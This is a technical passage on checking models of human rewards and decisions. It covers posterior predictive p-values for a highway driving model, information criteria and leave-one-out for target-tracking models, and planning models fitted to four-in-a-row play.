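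In free-running simulation, a drive that departs from the recorded one isn't necessarily wrong, since the same person might have driven differently on another day, so the modeler should compare distributions over many drives. The surrounding traffic is harder to handle. If recorded vehicles replay their paths, they can't brake for a simulated driver who slows down or cuts in, and some of the resulting collisions would not happen on a real road. Letting the other vehicles react requires a model of their drivers, which also needs checking. Siebinga and colleagues don't separate collisions with the vehicle ahead from those with vehicles behind, so we can't tell how many of the 875 collisions would not have happened on a real road.

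### Posterior predictive p-values

When the modeler simulates many datasets, a single number can summarize how unusual the real one looks. The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that a simulated dataset has a discrepancy statistic at least as large as the observed one:

$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the real data, $T$ is the statistic, and $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated dataset. In practice, the modeler estimates $p$ by counting simulated datasets. If 30 of 1,000 have an average time gap at least as large as the real one, $p$ is 0.03. A value close to 1 is as bad as one close to 0, since it means nearly all the simulated average gaps are too large.

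When a model is correct, an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of samples. A posterior predictive p-value usually does so less often, because the modeler fits and checks the model on the same data. For example, suppose time gaps at lane changes follow a normal distribution, and the model is correct except that its mean must be estimated from $n$ drivers. If the statistic is the average gap, the simulated averages center on the observed average, because the modeler used the same gaps to estimate the mean. The p-value is then about 0.5 in every sample, so the model always passes this check.

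The fit only partly determines most statistics. One example is the tenth percentile, the gap that the closest 10% of drivers fall below. The variances here are in multiples of $\sigma^2/n$, the variance of an average of $n$ gaps. For large samples, the simulated percentiles have a variance of 3.92, of which 2.92 comes from drawing $n$ drivers and 1 from uncertainty about the mean. The observed percentile varies around the center of the simulated ones with a variance of only 1.92. This is because when the sample happens to contain many drivers with short gaps, the estimated mean falls too, which shifts the simulations toward the data they are compared with.

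The real data therefore look more typical than they should. When the model is correct, the data fall in the outer 5% of its simulations in only about 0.5% of samples. This makes the test conservative, as Keane and Wolpin's chi-squared tests were for the same reason.

Fitting the model to some drivers and computing the statistic on others fixes this. With $n$ drivers in each group, the difference between the new drivers' percentile and the center of the simulations has a variance of 3.92, of which 2.92 comes from sampling the new drivers and 1 from the error in the estimated mean. The simulations have the same variance, so a correct model now fails 5% of the time, as intended.

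*Bayesian inference to study a signal with two or more decaying particles* (Alvarez, 2022) uses a check of this kind in particle physics, with the model's predicted probability of the data as the statistic. The score is the chance that a simulated dataset is less probable under the model than the held-out one. A low score means that the held-out data fall where the model assigns little probability, and a high score means that the predictions are spread too widely. Alvarez treats 0.5 as ideal, but a correct model is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.3 on one held-out set is no cause for concern.

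For highway data, the held-out unit should probably be a whole recording, because vehicles in the same traffic react to each other. Siebinga and colleagues held nothing out. They argue that they didn't need to, because the fitting allows for imperfect human driving while the simulated driver optimizes fully, so simulated and human behavior can differ even in the same situation. That is true, but the test still isn't independent of the fit. Their conclusion holds anyway, because reusing the data tends to make a model look better, and this one still failed. Holding out drivers would also have required them to specify how weights vary across people, because they fitted separate weights to every lane change and so had none for a new driver.

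### What to do when a model fails

Brathwaite's advice to ask where a model goes wrong, and by how much, applies to driving too, even though a p-value makes it easy to simply accept or reject the model. Alvarez observes that there is no standard rule for when a failed check calls for changing the model, since that depends on what the change would require and whether the model already captures what matters.

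The highway study supports this view. The fact that 40% of maneuvers were correct shows that something is wrong, but not what to change. Siebinga and colleagues sorted the failures into collisions, departures from the road and missed lane changes, then watched some of the collisions, which led them to the penalty for being close to other cars. They propose replacing it with one based on time to collision, so that a driver could move in close behind a car that is pulling away without appearing to accept the risk of a crash.

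Someone building a controller still has to decide whether the model is accurate enough to use. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not set a threshold without a specific controller, because the largest tolerable error depends on it. The direction of the error also matters. A controller will drive too cautiously if the model predicts that other drivers cut in more closely than they do. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver in the next lane will stay there, the controller may accelerate into the space she is about to enter.

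## Tracking a moving target: information criteria and approximate leave-one-out

In a laboratory task the experimenter sets the goal, whereas a modeler of highway driving has to guess which features belong in the driver's reward. The modeler of a laboratory task still has to infer what else people care about, such as saving effort, and what errors they make. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalyzed three experiments in which participants followed a moving target. They compared four models using a score that estimates held-out fit without setting any data aside.

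In the main experiment, which Bonnen and colleagues published in 2015, three people followed a blurred blob with a mouse cursor. Sixty times a second, the blob jumped a random distance with a standard deviation of one pixel. The blob came in six widths, and the wider ones were fainter and harder to see. Each person completed 20 trials of 20 seconds at each width, for a total of 120 trials and 144,000 time steps.

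### From an ideal observer to a mistaken actor

Each of the four models contains the previous one as a special case.

| Model | Reward | Rationality model |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | None | Noisy sight of the target |
| Optimal actor | Penalty for distance from the target | Also noisy sight of the cursor and random errors of movement |
| Bounded actor | Also a cost of moving | As for the optimal actor |
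| Subjective actor | As for the bounded actor | Also possibly mistaken beliefs about how the target moves |

The ideal observer is a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It only estimates where the target is, and the model treats that estimate as the cursor position. The other models choose movements that minimize the expected value of

$$\sum_t \left[(x_t - z_t)^2 + c\,u_t^2\right]$$

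where $x_t$ is the target's position, $z_t$ the cursor's, and $u_t$ the velocity the person chooses. The optimal actor has a movement cost $c$ of zero. In the last two models $c$ is a free parameter, and it is the only part of the reward that Straub and Rothkopf estimate.

The actor in these models always makes the best movement given what she believes, rather than choosing by a softmax rule, and her behavior varies because her eyes and hand are noisy. Multiplying both costs by the same number would not change her movements, so Straub and Rothkopf could fix the weight on distance at 1. As they confirmed to a reviewer, the size of $c$ also depends on the modeler's convention for how far one unit of action moves the cursor. Doubling that distance makes $c$ four times as large for the same behavior.

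The subjective actor may misjudge how far the target jumps, and may also believe that the target has a gradually changing velocity. The real target has no velocity, so an actor who sees a trend in a few random jumps will overshoot and have to come back. These beliefs belong to the rationality model, and the bounded and subjective actors have the same preferences.

### Poor sight and costly movement both cause lag

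Suppose the cursor is a distance $g$ from where the actor thinks the target is. Moving it by $v$ in one frame costs $\rho v^2$, in units where being one pixel off target for a frame costs 1. If a gap of $g$ costs $Vg^2$ in total from now on, she chooses $v$ to minimize $\rho v^2 + V(g-v)^2$. The best choice closes a fraction $V/(V+\rho)$ of the gap. For the total cost to be consistent from one frame to the next, $V^2$ must equal $V+\rho$, so the fraction comes out as

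$$\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4\rho}}$$

With no movement cost she closes the whole gap at once. With $\rho = 90$ she closes 10% of it per frame.

When the ideal observer sees the target away from where it expected, it shifts its estimate by only a fraction of the difference, because the sighting may be wrong. The formula above also gives this fraction, with $\rho$ now the variance of a single sighting divided by the variance of the target's jumps. A person's cursor may therefore lag behind the target because they see poorly or because they dislike moving.

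Noisy sight and a movement cost can both explain the lag, but only noisy sight also makes the cursor jitter. In a model without the cost, noisy sight is the only source of lag, so fitting the model tends to overestimate how noisy the sight is. Straub and Rothkopf saw this when they refitted simulated data.

### AIC and BIC

Leaving out each of 120 trials in turn would mean fitting every model 120 times per person, which information criteria avoid. The oldest, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), starts from the maximized log-likelihood $\log \hat L$ and subtracts the number of parameters $k$:

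$$\log \hat L - k$$

Fitting $k$ parameters raises the log-likelihood of the sample by about $k/2$ above what the best possible parameter values would score. On a new sample of the same size, the fitted values score about $k/2$ below those best values. The gap between the two is $k$, so AIC estimates the log score on new data. (Most software reports minus twice this quantity, so that lower is better.)

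The argument holds only when the sample is large, the model is roughly right, and each parameter's estimate can fall on either side of its true value. A movement cost, for example, can't be negative, so if someone's true cost is zero, the estimate can err only upward, and the correct penalty is about half a nat instead of one.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty that grows with the sample size $n$:

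$$\log \hat L - \frac{k}{2}\log n$$

BIC approximates the log marginal likelihood, not held-out fit. The marginal likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the data before any fitting. Because the approximation leaves out terms that don't grow with $n$, differences of a nat or two mean little.

It is also often unclear what $n$ is. On the doubled scale that software reports, the penalty per parameter is $\log n$. For the Borlänge drivers, that is 7.5 if $n$ is the 1,832 trips and 10.5 if it is the 37,000 turns. The choice doesn't matter there, because letting the temperature vary added three parameters and raised the log-likelihood by more than 90 nats.

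The choice of $n$ does matter for Rust's bus engines. Changing the forward-looking model's running cost from linear to quadratic adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood by 2.4 nats. If $n$ is the number of monthly decisions (8,156), the penalty is 4.5 nats and the linear cost has the better BIC. If $n$ is the number of buses (104) or replacements (60), the penalty is 2.3 or 2.0 nats and the quadratic cost has a slightly better BIC.

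In principle, $n$ should count the independent pieces of information about the parameter in question. If decisions are independent once the situation is known, $n$ is the number of decisions. For a parameter that describes how much a preference varies across people, $n$ is the number of people. No single $n$ is right for a model with both kinds of parameter, so a modeler who reports BIC should try each defensible $n$ and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

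### WAIC and Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out

Straub and Rothkopf used the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which works with the whole posterior instead of a single best estimate. Let $p_i$ be the probability of trial $i$ under one set of parameters drawn from the posterior. WAIC averages $p_i$ over many draws, takes the logarithm, and subtracts the variance of $\log p_i$ across the draws:

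$$\sum_i \left[\log \operatorname{mean}(p_i) - \operatorname{var}(\log p_i)\right]$$

WAIC estimates the same quantity as leaving out each trial in turn, and doesn't require the posterior to have a particular shape. If plausible parameter values assign a trial different probabilities, that trial probably influenced the fit, so its score needs a larger correction. The published formula adds the variance, apparently a misprint, since the software used for the paper subtracts it.

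Leave-one-out can also be approximated more directly. The target is the log probability of each trial given all the others, $\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$. To imitate a fit that never saw trial $i$, the modeler gives each posterior draw a weight of $1/p_i$, so that draws which suited the trial count for less. With $S$ draws, this gives

$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(y_i \mid \theta_s)}\right]^{-1}$$

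Suppose a third of the draws give a trial a probability of 0.5, a third give it 0.4 and a third give it 0.1. The average is 0.33, which has a log score of −1.10. The leave-one-out estimate is 0.21, or −1.58, and WAIC gives −1.61, so both corrections lower the log score by about half a nat.

In this example, the third of the draws that fit the trial worst carries 69% of the weight. In real fits, a handful of draws can carry nearly all of it, and the estimate then depends on which draws happened to be sampled. Pareto smoothing reduces this problem by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights and replacing them with values from the curve. The fitted shape parameter $k$ (unrelated to the number of parameters) measures how heavy the tail is. When $k$ is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the estimate is reliable, and up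 to 0.7 it is usually still usable. Above 0.7, the modeler should refit without that trial or switch to ordinary cross-validation.

This warning is the main practical advantage over WAIC, which fails in the same cases with less warning. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, suggest distrusting WAIC when the variance for any single observation exceeds 0.4. The subjective actor has 11 parameters in the mouse experiment, because each blob width has its own visual noise. If the model were right, the variances would add up to roughly 11, an average of 0.09 per trial. Trials that the model describes badly could still exceed 0.4.

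### Leave out trials, not time steps

All these scores depend on what counts as one observation. Straub and Rothkopf counted each whole trial as one. Leaving out single time steps would have been a weak test, because the model would still have been fitted to the rest of the same trial.

Suppose a cursor moves in a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of one pixel. A model that predicts each position from the earlier ones has a typical error of one pixel. If the model also uses the position that comes afterward, its best guess is halfway between the two neighboring positions, and the typical error falls to 0.71 pixels. This raises the log score by 0.35 nats per time step, or about 50,000 nats over one person's data, although the model is no better at predicting what the person will do.

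A milder version of this mistake is common in software, where each prediction uses only earlier positions but the parameters are fitted to the whole trial. This makes little difference with 11 parameters and 144,000 time steps. It becomes serious if the model has quantities that vary during a trial, such as attention from second to second, because the fit then uses later movements to estimate their earlier values.

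Leaving out whole trials solves the problem if the trials are interchangeable. If people learn or tire, a model fitted to trials 1–59 and 61–120 still has an unfair advantage on trial 60. Leave-future-out validation predicts each trial from earlier ones only:

$$\sum_{t=L}^{n-1} \log p(y_{t+1} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

Here $L$ is the number of trials the modeler sets aside for the first fit. In *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2020) reduce computation by reweighting an earlier fit and refitting only when the Pareto $k$ gets too high. Early predictions rest on few trials, so the score partly measures how few trials a model needs to be fitted well.

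### Which model won

| Experiment | Participants | Best WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Following a blob with a mouse | 3 people | Subjective actor for all three |
| Following a circle with a tracked hand | 3 people | Subjective actor for two, bounded actor for one |
| Following a moving pattern by eye | 1 person, 2 macaques, 1 marmoset | Subjective actor for all four |

Adding the movement cost improved the score most, and adding mistaken beliefs made a smaller difference. Straub and Rothkopf also converted the mouse scores into Akaike weights, which sum to 1 across the models. Each weight is proportional to $\exp(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is how much worse a model's WAIC is than the best model's on the doubled scale. The subjective actor's weight was above 0.98 for all three people, and the ideal observer's was zero to machine precision.

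A weight of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a lead of 3.9 nats over one rival is enough to produce it, and the formula doesn't account for sampling error in that lead.

A reviewer of *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* gave another reason to doubt the size of the differences, which is that the models assume movement errors are independent between time steps about 17 milliseconds apart. Real errors probably last longer, so the 144,000 time steps contain less information than the likelihood assumes. Straub and Rothkopf agreed that this could exaggerate the differences, but replied that the differences were around 10,000 and that all four models share the assumption.

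That reply is convincing for the movement cost. Even if only one time step in ten carried independent information, a difference of 1,000 would remain. It is less convincing for the mistaken beliefs, where the gap is smaller and the simplification may not affect the models equally. The models leave out the hand's inertia, which tends to keep it moving in the same direction. The subjective actor also tends to keep moving in the same direction, because she believes the target has a velocity. The fitted model includes such a belief for two of the three mouse users, but some of that apparent belief could be inertia or lasting errors of movement.

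Straub and Rothkopf ran a harder test on the hand-tracking data, which had five conditions with targets that jumped by different amounts. They fitted each model to four conditions and predicted the fifth. The subjective actor predicted best in 14 of the 15 cases. These include at least four of the five conditions for the person for whom the bounded actor had the better WAIC, so the two methods give different results for that person.

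The subjective actor's estimates of visual noise also varied least when different conditions were left out, with a standard deviation of 0.25 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) compared with 0.52 for the ideal observer. This is weaker support because any two fits shared at least three conditions, and a stable estimate can still be wrong.

### Two checks on the winner

For a predictive check, Straub and Rothkopf used the correlation between the target's velocity and the cursor's velocity at each time lag. The plot of this correlation against lag shows how quickly and strongly a person responds to a jump. They simulated 20 trials from the ideal observer and from the subjective actor. The correlation between simulated and real curves was 0.61 for the ideal observer and 0.86 for the subjective actor.

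The statistic is well chosen, since the fit does not target it directly and the movement cost should explain lag. However, a correlation of 0.86 does not show whether the model responds as strongly as people do, because a simulated person who responded half as strongly at every lag would still score 1. The comparison also skips the two intermediate models, so it doesn't show whether costs or beliefs brought the improvement. Before fitting, Straub and Rothkopf had shifted the responses by 12 time steps to remove a constant reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so the models did not have to explain the whole delay.

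The other check compares a fitted parameter with a separate measurement, which few studies of rewards can do. The same three people had done a standard vision test, in which they saw two blobs in turn and judged their relative position. This test measures visual noise with hardly any movement. Across blob widths, the noise inferred from tracking had a correlation above 0.88 with the test results for every person, under both the ideal observer and the subjective actor.

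Straub and Rothkopf originally reported that, for the five easier widths, the subjective actor's estimates were on average 1.20 times the test values and the ideal observer's were 1.73 times. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) explained in *Correction* that their code had multiplied by $\sqrt 2$ instead of dividing. The correct ratios are 2.39 and 3.46, and for the faintest blob they are 4.40 and 5.87.

So the model that won by thousands of nats still estimates people's visual noise at more than twice its measured value. Part of the gap may come from converting the test results. However, the conversion assumes that people combined all 15 frames of each blob perfectly, and if they combined them less well, the true noise per frame would be lower and the gap wider. For the faintest blob, Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up tracking a target they could still see, or that the eye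 gathers light over longer periods. Either explanation would mean that the model leaves something out, and the fitted movement cost may also be partly compensating for it.

### Other tasks and other costs

The tracking models have exact solutions because their costs are quadratic, their noise is normally distributed and the cursor responds in proportion to the action. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to tasks such as reaching with a jointed arm by treating the problem as linear close to the observed movement. In four simulated tasks, the method's median errors in recovering the true parameters ranged from 11% to 41%, compared with 93% to 382% for a maximum causal entropy method that did not account for noisy perception. The new method had an advantage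 because the simulated agents followed the model it assumes.

One simulation by Straub and colleagues shows how an omission in the rationality model can lead to inferring a false preference. An agent has to reach a target in a room where it can judge its position well only near a light, so it goes to the light first and then to the target. The agent had no preference for the light, and their method correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty. The rival method inferred that the agent liked being on that side of the room.

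When costs are not quadratic, the best action has no formula, so the computer must search for it at every step of the fit. Amortized inference does this work in advance. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, trained a neural network to act well under a range of rewards and beliefs, then searched for the rewards and beliefs that best explained a simulated agent's actions. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, applied the idea to single movements, such as throwing at a target. Their network took 10 minutes to train, after which a full Bayesian fit to 60 trials took 10 seconds.

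Fits this fast make it practical to compare many cost functions, and they also show where comparison is hopeless. Suppose someone dislikes effort and throws short. If her cost is $\beta$ times the squared error plus $1-\beta$ times the squared length of the throw, the distance she aims for is proportional to

$$\beta\,\mu^{w}\,m^{1-w}$$

Here $m$ is the distance she sees, $\mu$ is the distance at which she expects targets, and $w$ is the weight she puts on that expectation, which grows as her sight worsens. $\beta$ and $\mu$ affect her throws only through the product $\beta\mu^w$. With $w = 0.5$, a person with $\beta = 0.9$ who expects targets at 1.5 meters aims exactly like a person who doesn't mind effort ($\beta = 1$) and expects them at 1.215 meters. Every score in this section would be the same for both explanations.

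Adding a second level of visibility makes the two explanations predict different behavior, which adding trials at the same level can't do. If the target is clearer and $w$ drops to 0.2, the second person aims about 6.5% farther than the first. Straub and colleagues confirmed in simulations that 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility give better estimates of effort and expectation than 90 trials at one level.

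They then fitted seven cost functions to real data from throwing bean bags, sliding a virtual puck and reproducing forces, and compared them by Pareto-smoothed leave-one-out, presenting one example person per task. For the bean bags, a cost that treats overshooting and undershooting differently had a slight advantage. The puck data were inconclusive. For the forces, absolute error plus a cost of effort predicted best, and the person's inferred expectations varied greatly with the cost function. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, likewise warn that researchers usually assume quadratic costs for mathematical convenience, with no guarantee that those costs are right.

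### Choosing the best of many models

Whether a "slight advantage" means anything depends on its standard error. Let $d_i$ be the difference between two models' log scores on trial $i$. The standard error of the total difference over $n$ independent trials is

$$\sqrt{n \operatorname{var}(d_i)}$$

If one model is better by an average of 0.1 nats per trial over 120 trials, and the per-trial differences have a standard deviation of 1 nat, it leads by 12 nats with a standard error of 11, which could easily be chance. The modeler has to work with per-trial differences because some trials are hard for every model. If each model's own scores had a standard deviation of 30 nats across trials, its total would have a standard error of about 330 nats, which would hide even a large and consistent lead.

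The trials must also be independent with respect to the claim being made. Trials from one person support claims about that person. For claims about people in general, each person counts as one observation, and three people are too few to give a useful standard error. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that the formula also understates uncertainty when the sample is small, when the models make nearly the same predictions, or when outliers distort the scores.

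Choosing among many models creates a bias that the standard error doesn't account for. Suppose several feature sets are equally good, and their scores have independent errors with standard deviation $s$. On average, the highest score will exceed that set's true score by $1.35s$ if there are seven sets, $1.5s$ if there are ten, and $2.5s$ if there are a hundred. Twelve optional features give 4,096 possible sets. If their errors were independent, the highest score would be about $3.6s$ too high, though sets that share features have similar errors, which reduces the bias.

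A rough correction subtracts the gain expected from luck. If a modeler tries 100 feature sets, each with a standard error of 11 nats relative to a simple model, and the best gains 30, chance alone would produce about 28 of those nats. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2024) develops a more careful version of this correction. Choosing the features with one part of the data and scoring the chosen model on trials that had no role in the choice is safer still. This precaution matters as much for held-out scores as for information criteria.

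### Can leave-one-out settle on the true model?

Even in a single comparison with unlimited data, leave-one-out may never favor one model with certainty. *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2019) illustrates this by testing a general law on data in which an event happens $n$ times out of $n$. Under one model, the event always happens. Under the other, it happens at an unknown rate, with every rate equally plausible in advance.

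The law gives each left-out observation a probability of 1. The other model, having seen the remaining $n-1$, gives it $n/(n+1)$. The law's total lead is therefore

$$n \log\frac{n+1}{n}$$

which is 0.95 nats after ten observations and never exceeds 1. Converted to a weight, the support for the law stops at 73% however long the run continues. The marginal likelihood, by contrast, favors the law by a factor of $n+1$, which grows without limit. The difference arises because leave-one-out asks how well each model predicts one more observation, and after a thousand successes both predict it almost perfectly.

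Vehtari, Simpson, Yao and Gelman replied in 2019 that experienced users do not apply leave-one-out this way. They argued that no single number should decide between models, and that cross-validation is meant for cases where no candidate is exactly true. Danielle Navarro questioned how much toy problems can teach psychologists, whose models are all known to be wrong in systematic ways. In a rejoinder, Gronau and Wagenmakers defended using Bayes' rule to compare models as well as to estimate parameters, and listed further limitations of leave-one-out methods.

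One weakness of the marginal likelihood is that it depends on the width of the prior. If Straub and Rothkopf had made their prior for the movement cost ten times wider, the log marginal likelihood of the bounded actor would have dropped by about 2.3 nats, while its leave-one-out score would hardly have changed. When every candidate is wrong, the marginal likelihood also puts more and more weight on the least bad one as data accumulate.

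For models of human rewards, the reply by Vehtari and colleagues seems more nearly right, since nobody believes that a person's cost is exactly quadratic or that her errors are exactly normal. Gronau and Wagenmakers' example still matters when a simpler model makes an exact claim, such as that the cost of moving is zero. Even if that claim were true, leave-one-out would give it at most weak support. A modeler who wants to know whether people mind moving would learn more from the estimated cost and its uncertainty than from the leave-one-out score.

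## Board games: testing planning models when the goal is known

The rules of a board game define what counts as winning, so the modeler has even less of the reward to infer than in the tracking tasks. But people can't think through every consequence of a move, so the modeler still has to explain how they choose. Checking predictive fit therefore mainly tests the rationality model.

Softmax choice over the true values of moves explains little of how people play board games. A move's true value is the result if both sides play perfectly afterward: a win, a draw or a loss. When ten moves all lead to a draw, softmax gives them the same probability at any temperature, yet people clearly prefer some of them to others. Researchers therefore model players as bounded planners, who look a limited number of moves ahead and judge the positions they reach by rough signs of who is winning.

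### A planner for four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough test of such a planner. It uses a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on empty squares of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $10^{16}$ unfinished positions, far more than typical laboratory tasks have.

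The modeled player judges a position $s$ by a weighted sum of features:

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i\,[\phi_i(s,\text{self}) - \phi_i(s,\text{opponent})]$$

One feature measures how close a player's pieces are to the center. The other four count patterns: two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row. Another parameter rescales the patterns of whoever moves next, because a player with three in a row can win immediately if it is their turn, but the opponent can block if they move first.

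1. With a small probability, lapse and move at random. Otherwise, overlook each pattern on the board with some fixed probability, for the whole of this turn.
2. Judge the position after each legal move, with a random error each time, and discard moves that look worse than the best one by more than a threshold.
3. Follow the line of play that currently looks best for both sides to its end, and consider the next moves there in the same way.
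4. Pass the new values back up the line. A position is worth its best continuation if the player is to move, and its worst if the opponent is.
5. Stop with a fixed probability and play the best move found, or return to step 3.

Suppose one move looks worth 2.3 and another 1.8. The player examines the first move and finds a reply that lowers its value to 0.3, so the search switches to the second move, which now looks better.

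The model has ten parameters for each person: five weights, the rescaling, the threshold, and the probabilities of stopping, overlooking a pattern and lapsing. It has no temperature parameter. The standard deviation of the random error is fixed at 1 because, like a softmax temperature, it can't be estimated separately from the scale of the weights.

### Estimating a likelihood by simulation

The probability that this planner makes a given move cannot be calculated directly, because that would require summing over every combination of overlooked patterns, random errors and stopping times. The planner is easy to simulate, so the probability can be estimated by simulating, say, 100 moves and counting the share that match the person's. However, the logarithm of that share is too low on average, and it is minus infinity if no moves match.

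Van Opheusden and colleagues used inverse binomial sampling, which avoids both problems by simulating until the planner makes the person's move. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated log probability is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

A match on the first attempt gives an estimate of 0, on the second −1 and on the third −1.5. If each attempt matches with probability $p$, more than $k$ attempts are needed with probability $(1-p)^k$. The average estimate is therefore $-\sum_k (1-p)^k/k$, which equals $\log p$ exactly.

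The estimates are unbiased but noisy. Each person made about 137 moves in the main experiment, and with one estimate per move the total would have a standard error of roughly 10 nats, enough to hide many differences between models. Averaging 100 estimates per move would reduce this to about 1 nat. Because of all this simulation, fitting one model to one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

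### Comparing the planner with reduced versions

In the main experiment, 40 people played against each other without a time limit. Fitted to each person with five-fold cross-validation, the planner predicted 40.8% of held-out moves. Guessing at random among the empty squares would get about 4% right on a board with ten pieces. The planner also predicted people's moves better than a model that always makes an objectively correct move and breaks ties at random, which amounts to softmax over the true values with a temperature near zero.

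Van Opheusden and colleagues compared the planner with 22 alternatives. Some removed a component, such as the search. Others changed one, for example by searching every line to the same depth, or added one. Three components proved essential: judging positions by features, searching ahead, and overlooking patterns. Search matters most in positions where several moves look reasonable and can only be told apart by calculating ahead. In one such position, the version without search rates a losing move highest, and the reason it loses only becomes clear after a forced sequence of ten moves. Without overlooking, the model can't explain why people sometimes miss an immediate win.

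Van Opheusden and colleagues describe this algorithm as a parsimonious representative of a class of models, so the comparison supports search in general more strongly than it supports the algorithm's particular rules for pruning and stopping.

The planner also passed several predictive checks on held-out moves. Its simulated moves closely matched people's on statistics such as distance from the center as the board filled up. When 30 observers watched clips of games and judged whether people or the model had played them, they were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This check has limited power, since the clips averaged only nine moves and accuracy rose slightly with clip length.

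### Do better players plan further ahead?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts look further ahead or just recognize good positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions and refitted the model for each session. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the planner's search, averaged over a fixed set of positions.

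Planning depth rose by about one move over the five sessions, and players overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points, better attention for 46, and slightly worse feature weights for a loss of about 7, which leaves about 15 unexplained. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, but their feature weights improved too.

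The absolute planning depth is less certain than its relation to expertise. The fitted planner typically looks four to six moves ahead, which is more than people report. It stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version that stops once its choice is unlikely to change gives a lower depth, but people's moves can't determine the stopping threshold. The relation between depth and expertise held across a range of thresholds.

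Another experiment varied the time limit per move between games. Raising it from 5 to 20 seconds increased the inferred depth by about 0.6 moves ($p = 0.019$), as it should if depth measures how much people calculate. But people played no better with more time. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns, which canceled the benefit of the extra depth. It seems odd that people would notice less when they have longer to look, so errors in the two estimates may be partly offsetting each other.

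### The value function is fitted too

The rules fix the goal but not the value of having two in a row. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the weights on such features to each person's moves, and these weights play the same role in the model as the weights in a reward. A good fit therefore supports the search and the value function together, and an error in one could distort the other.

For example, suppose a player learns from experience that two crossing pairs of pieces usually lead to a win. She can then play for that pattern without looking ahead. The model has no feature for this pattern, but a deeper search would find the same moves. If practice teaches people such patterns, their planning depth will seem to grow even if they look no further ahead.

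Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out missing features. They found that planning depth and the weights of the existing features aren't easily confused, and that depth correlated with playing strength in every model variant with a search. One variant fixed the weights at values chosen to agree with the results of perfect play. This prevents the weights from absorbing differences in depth, but real differences in weights could then show up as differences in depth.

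Eye movements are more persuasive evidence of planning than the choices themselves. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, the squares that the fitted planner considered predicted where people looked, including squares it would use up to seven moves later. A player who only recognized patterns would have less reason to look at those later squares.

Including search doesn't always make models of this kind predict better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, fitted similar models to language models playing four-in-a-row. The language models wrote out their reasoning, so the search tree didn't have to be inferred. For every language model analyzed, a myopic version that judged only the position after the next move predicted moves better than one that used the whole tree. On turns where only one version was right, the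 myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full version 512 times.

### Using a neural network to find what the planner missed

Even a carefully tested planning model leaves much of people's play unexplained. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, 2023) used 10.9 million games from the mobile version, holding out 5% for testing. They trained neural networks of increasing size to predict people's moves from the board alone, until making the networks larger no longer improved the predictions. The best network is a direct behavior model, and its score estimates how predictable the moves are.

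| | Loss per move (nats) | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.17 | 34.9% |
| Neural network | 1.87 | 41.7% |

The gap of 0.30 nats means the network assigns about 35% more probability to people's moves on a typical turn. Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted a single set of planner parameters to all 1.2 million users, so neither model uses information about who is playing, and the comparison is fair in that respect. But the 34.9% isn't comparable with the 40.8% from the laboratory, where each person had their own parameters.

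Looking at the planner's worst predictions would not have revealed much about the cause of the gap. Most positions beyond the opening occurred only once, so a surprising move could be a slip or part of a pattern. The network pools information from similar positions, and Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore searched for positions where the two models disagreed most. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

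$$\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $q$ is the network's probability for each move and $p$ the planner's. This is how much worse the planner would score than the network, on average, if people really chose with the network's probabilities. Kuperwajs and colleagues then sorted the positions by disagreement, looked for shared features and made three additions to the planner.

The first addition was a preference for opening in a corner, especially the upper left, which has no strategic purpose. It improved the fit only slightly. The second, a weight for immediate threats, fixed a more serious fault. When attractive attacking moves were available, blocking the opponent's three in a row could score so poorly that the planner discarded the block before searching far enough to find the loss. People rarely make this mistake. Together, the two additions improved the fit by 0.031 nats, about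 a tenth of the gap. The third covered patterns that people seem to value even when there is no room to complete them. It corrected the predictions for the positions that had prompted it but made others worse, and the overall score did not improve.

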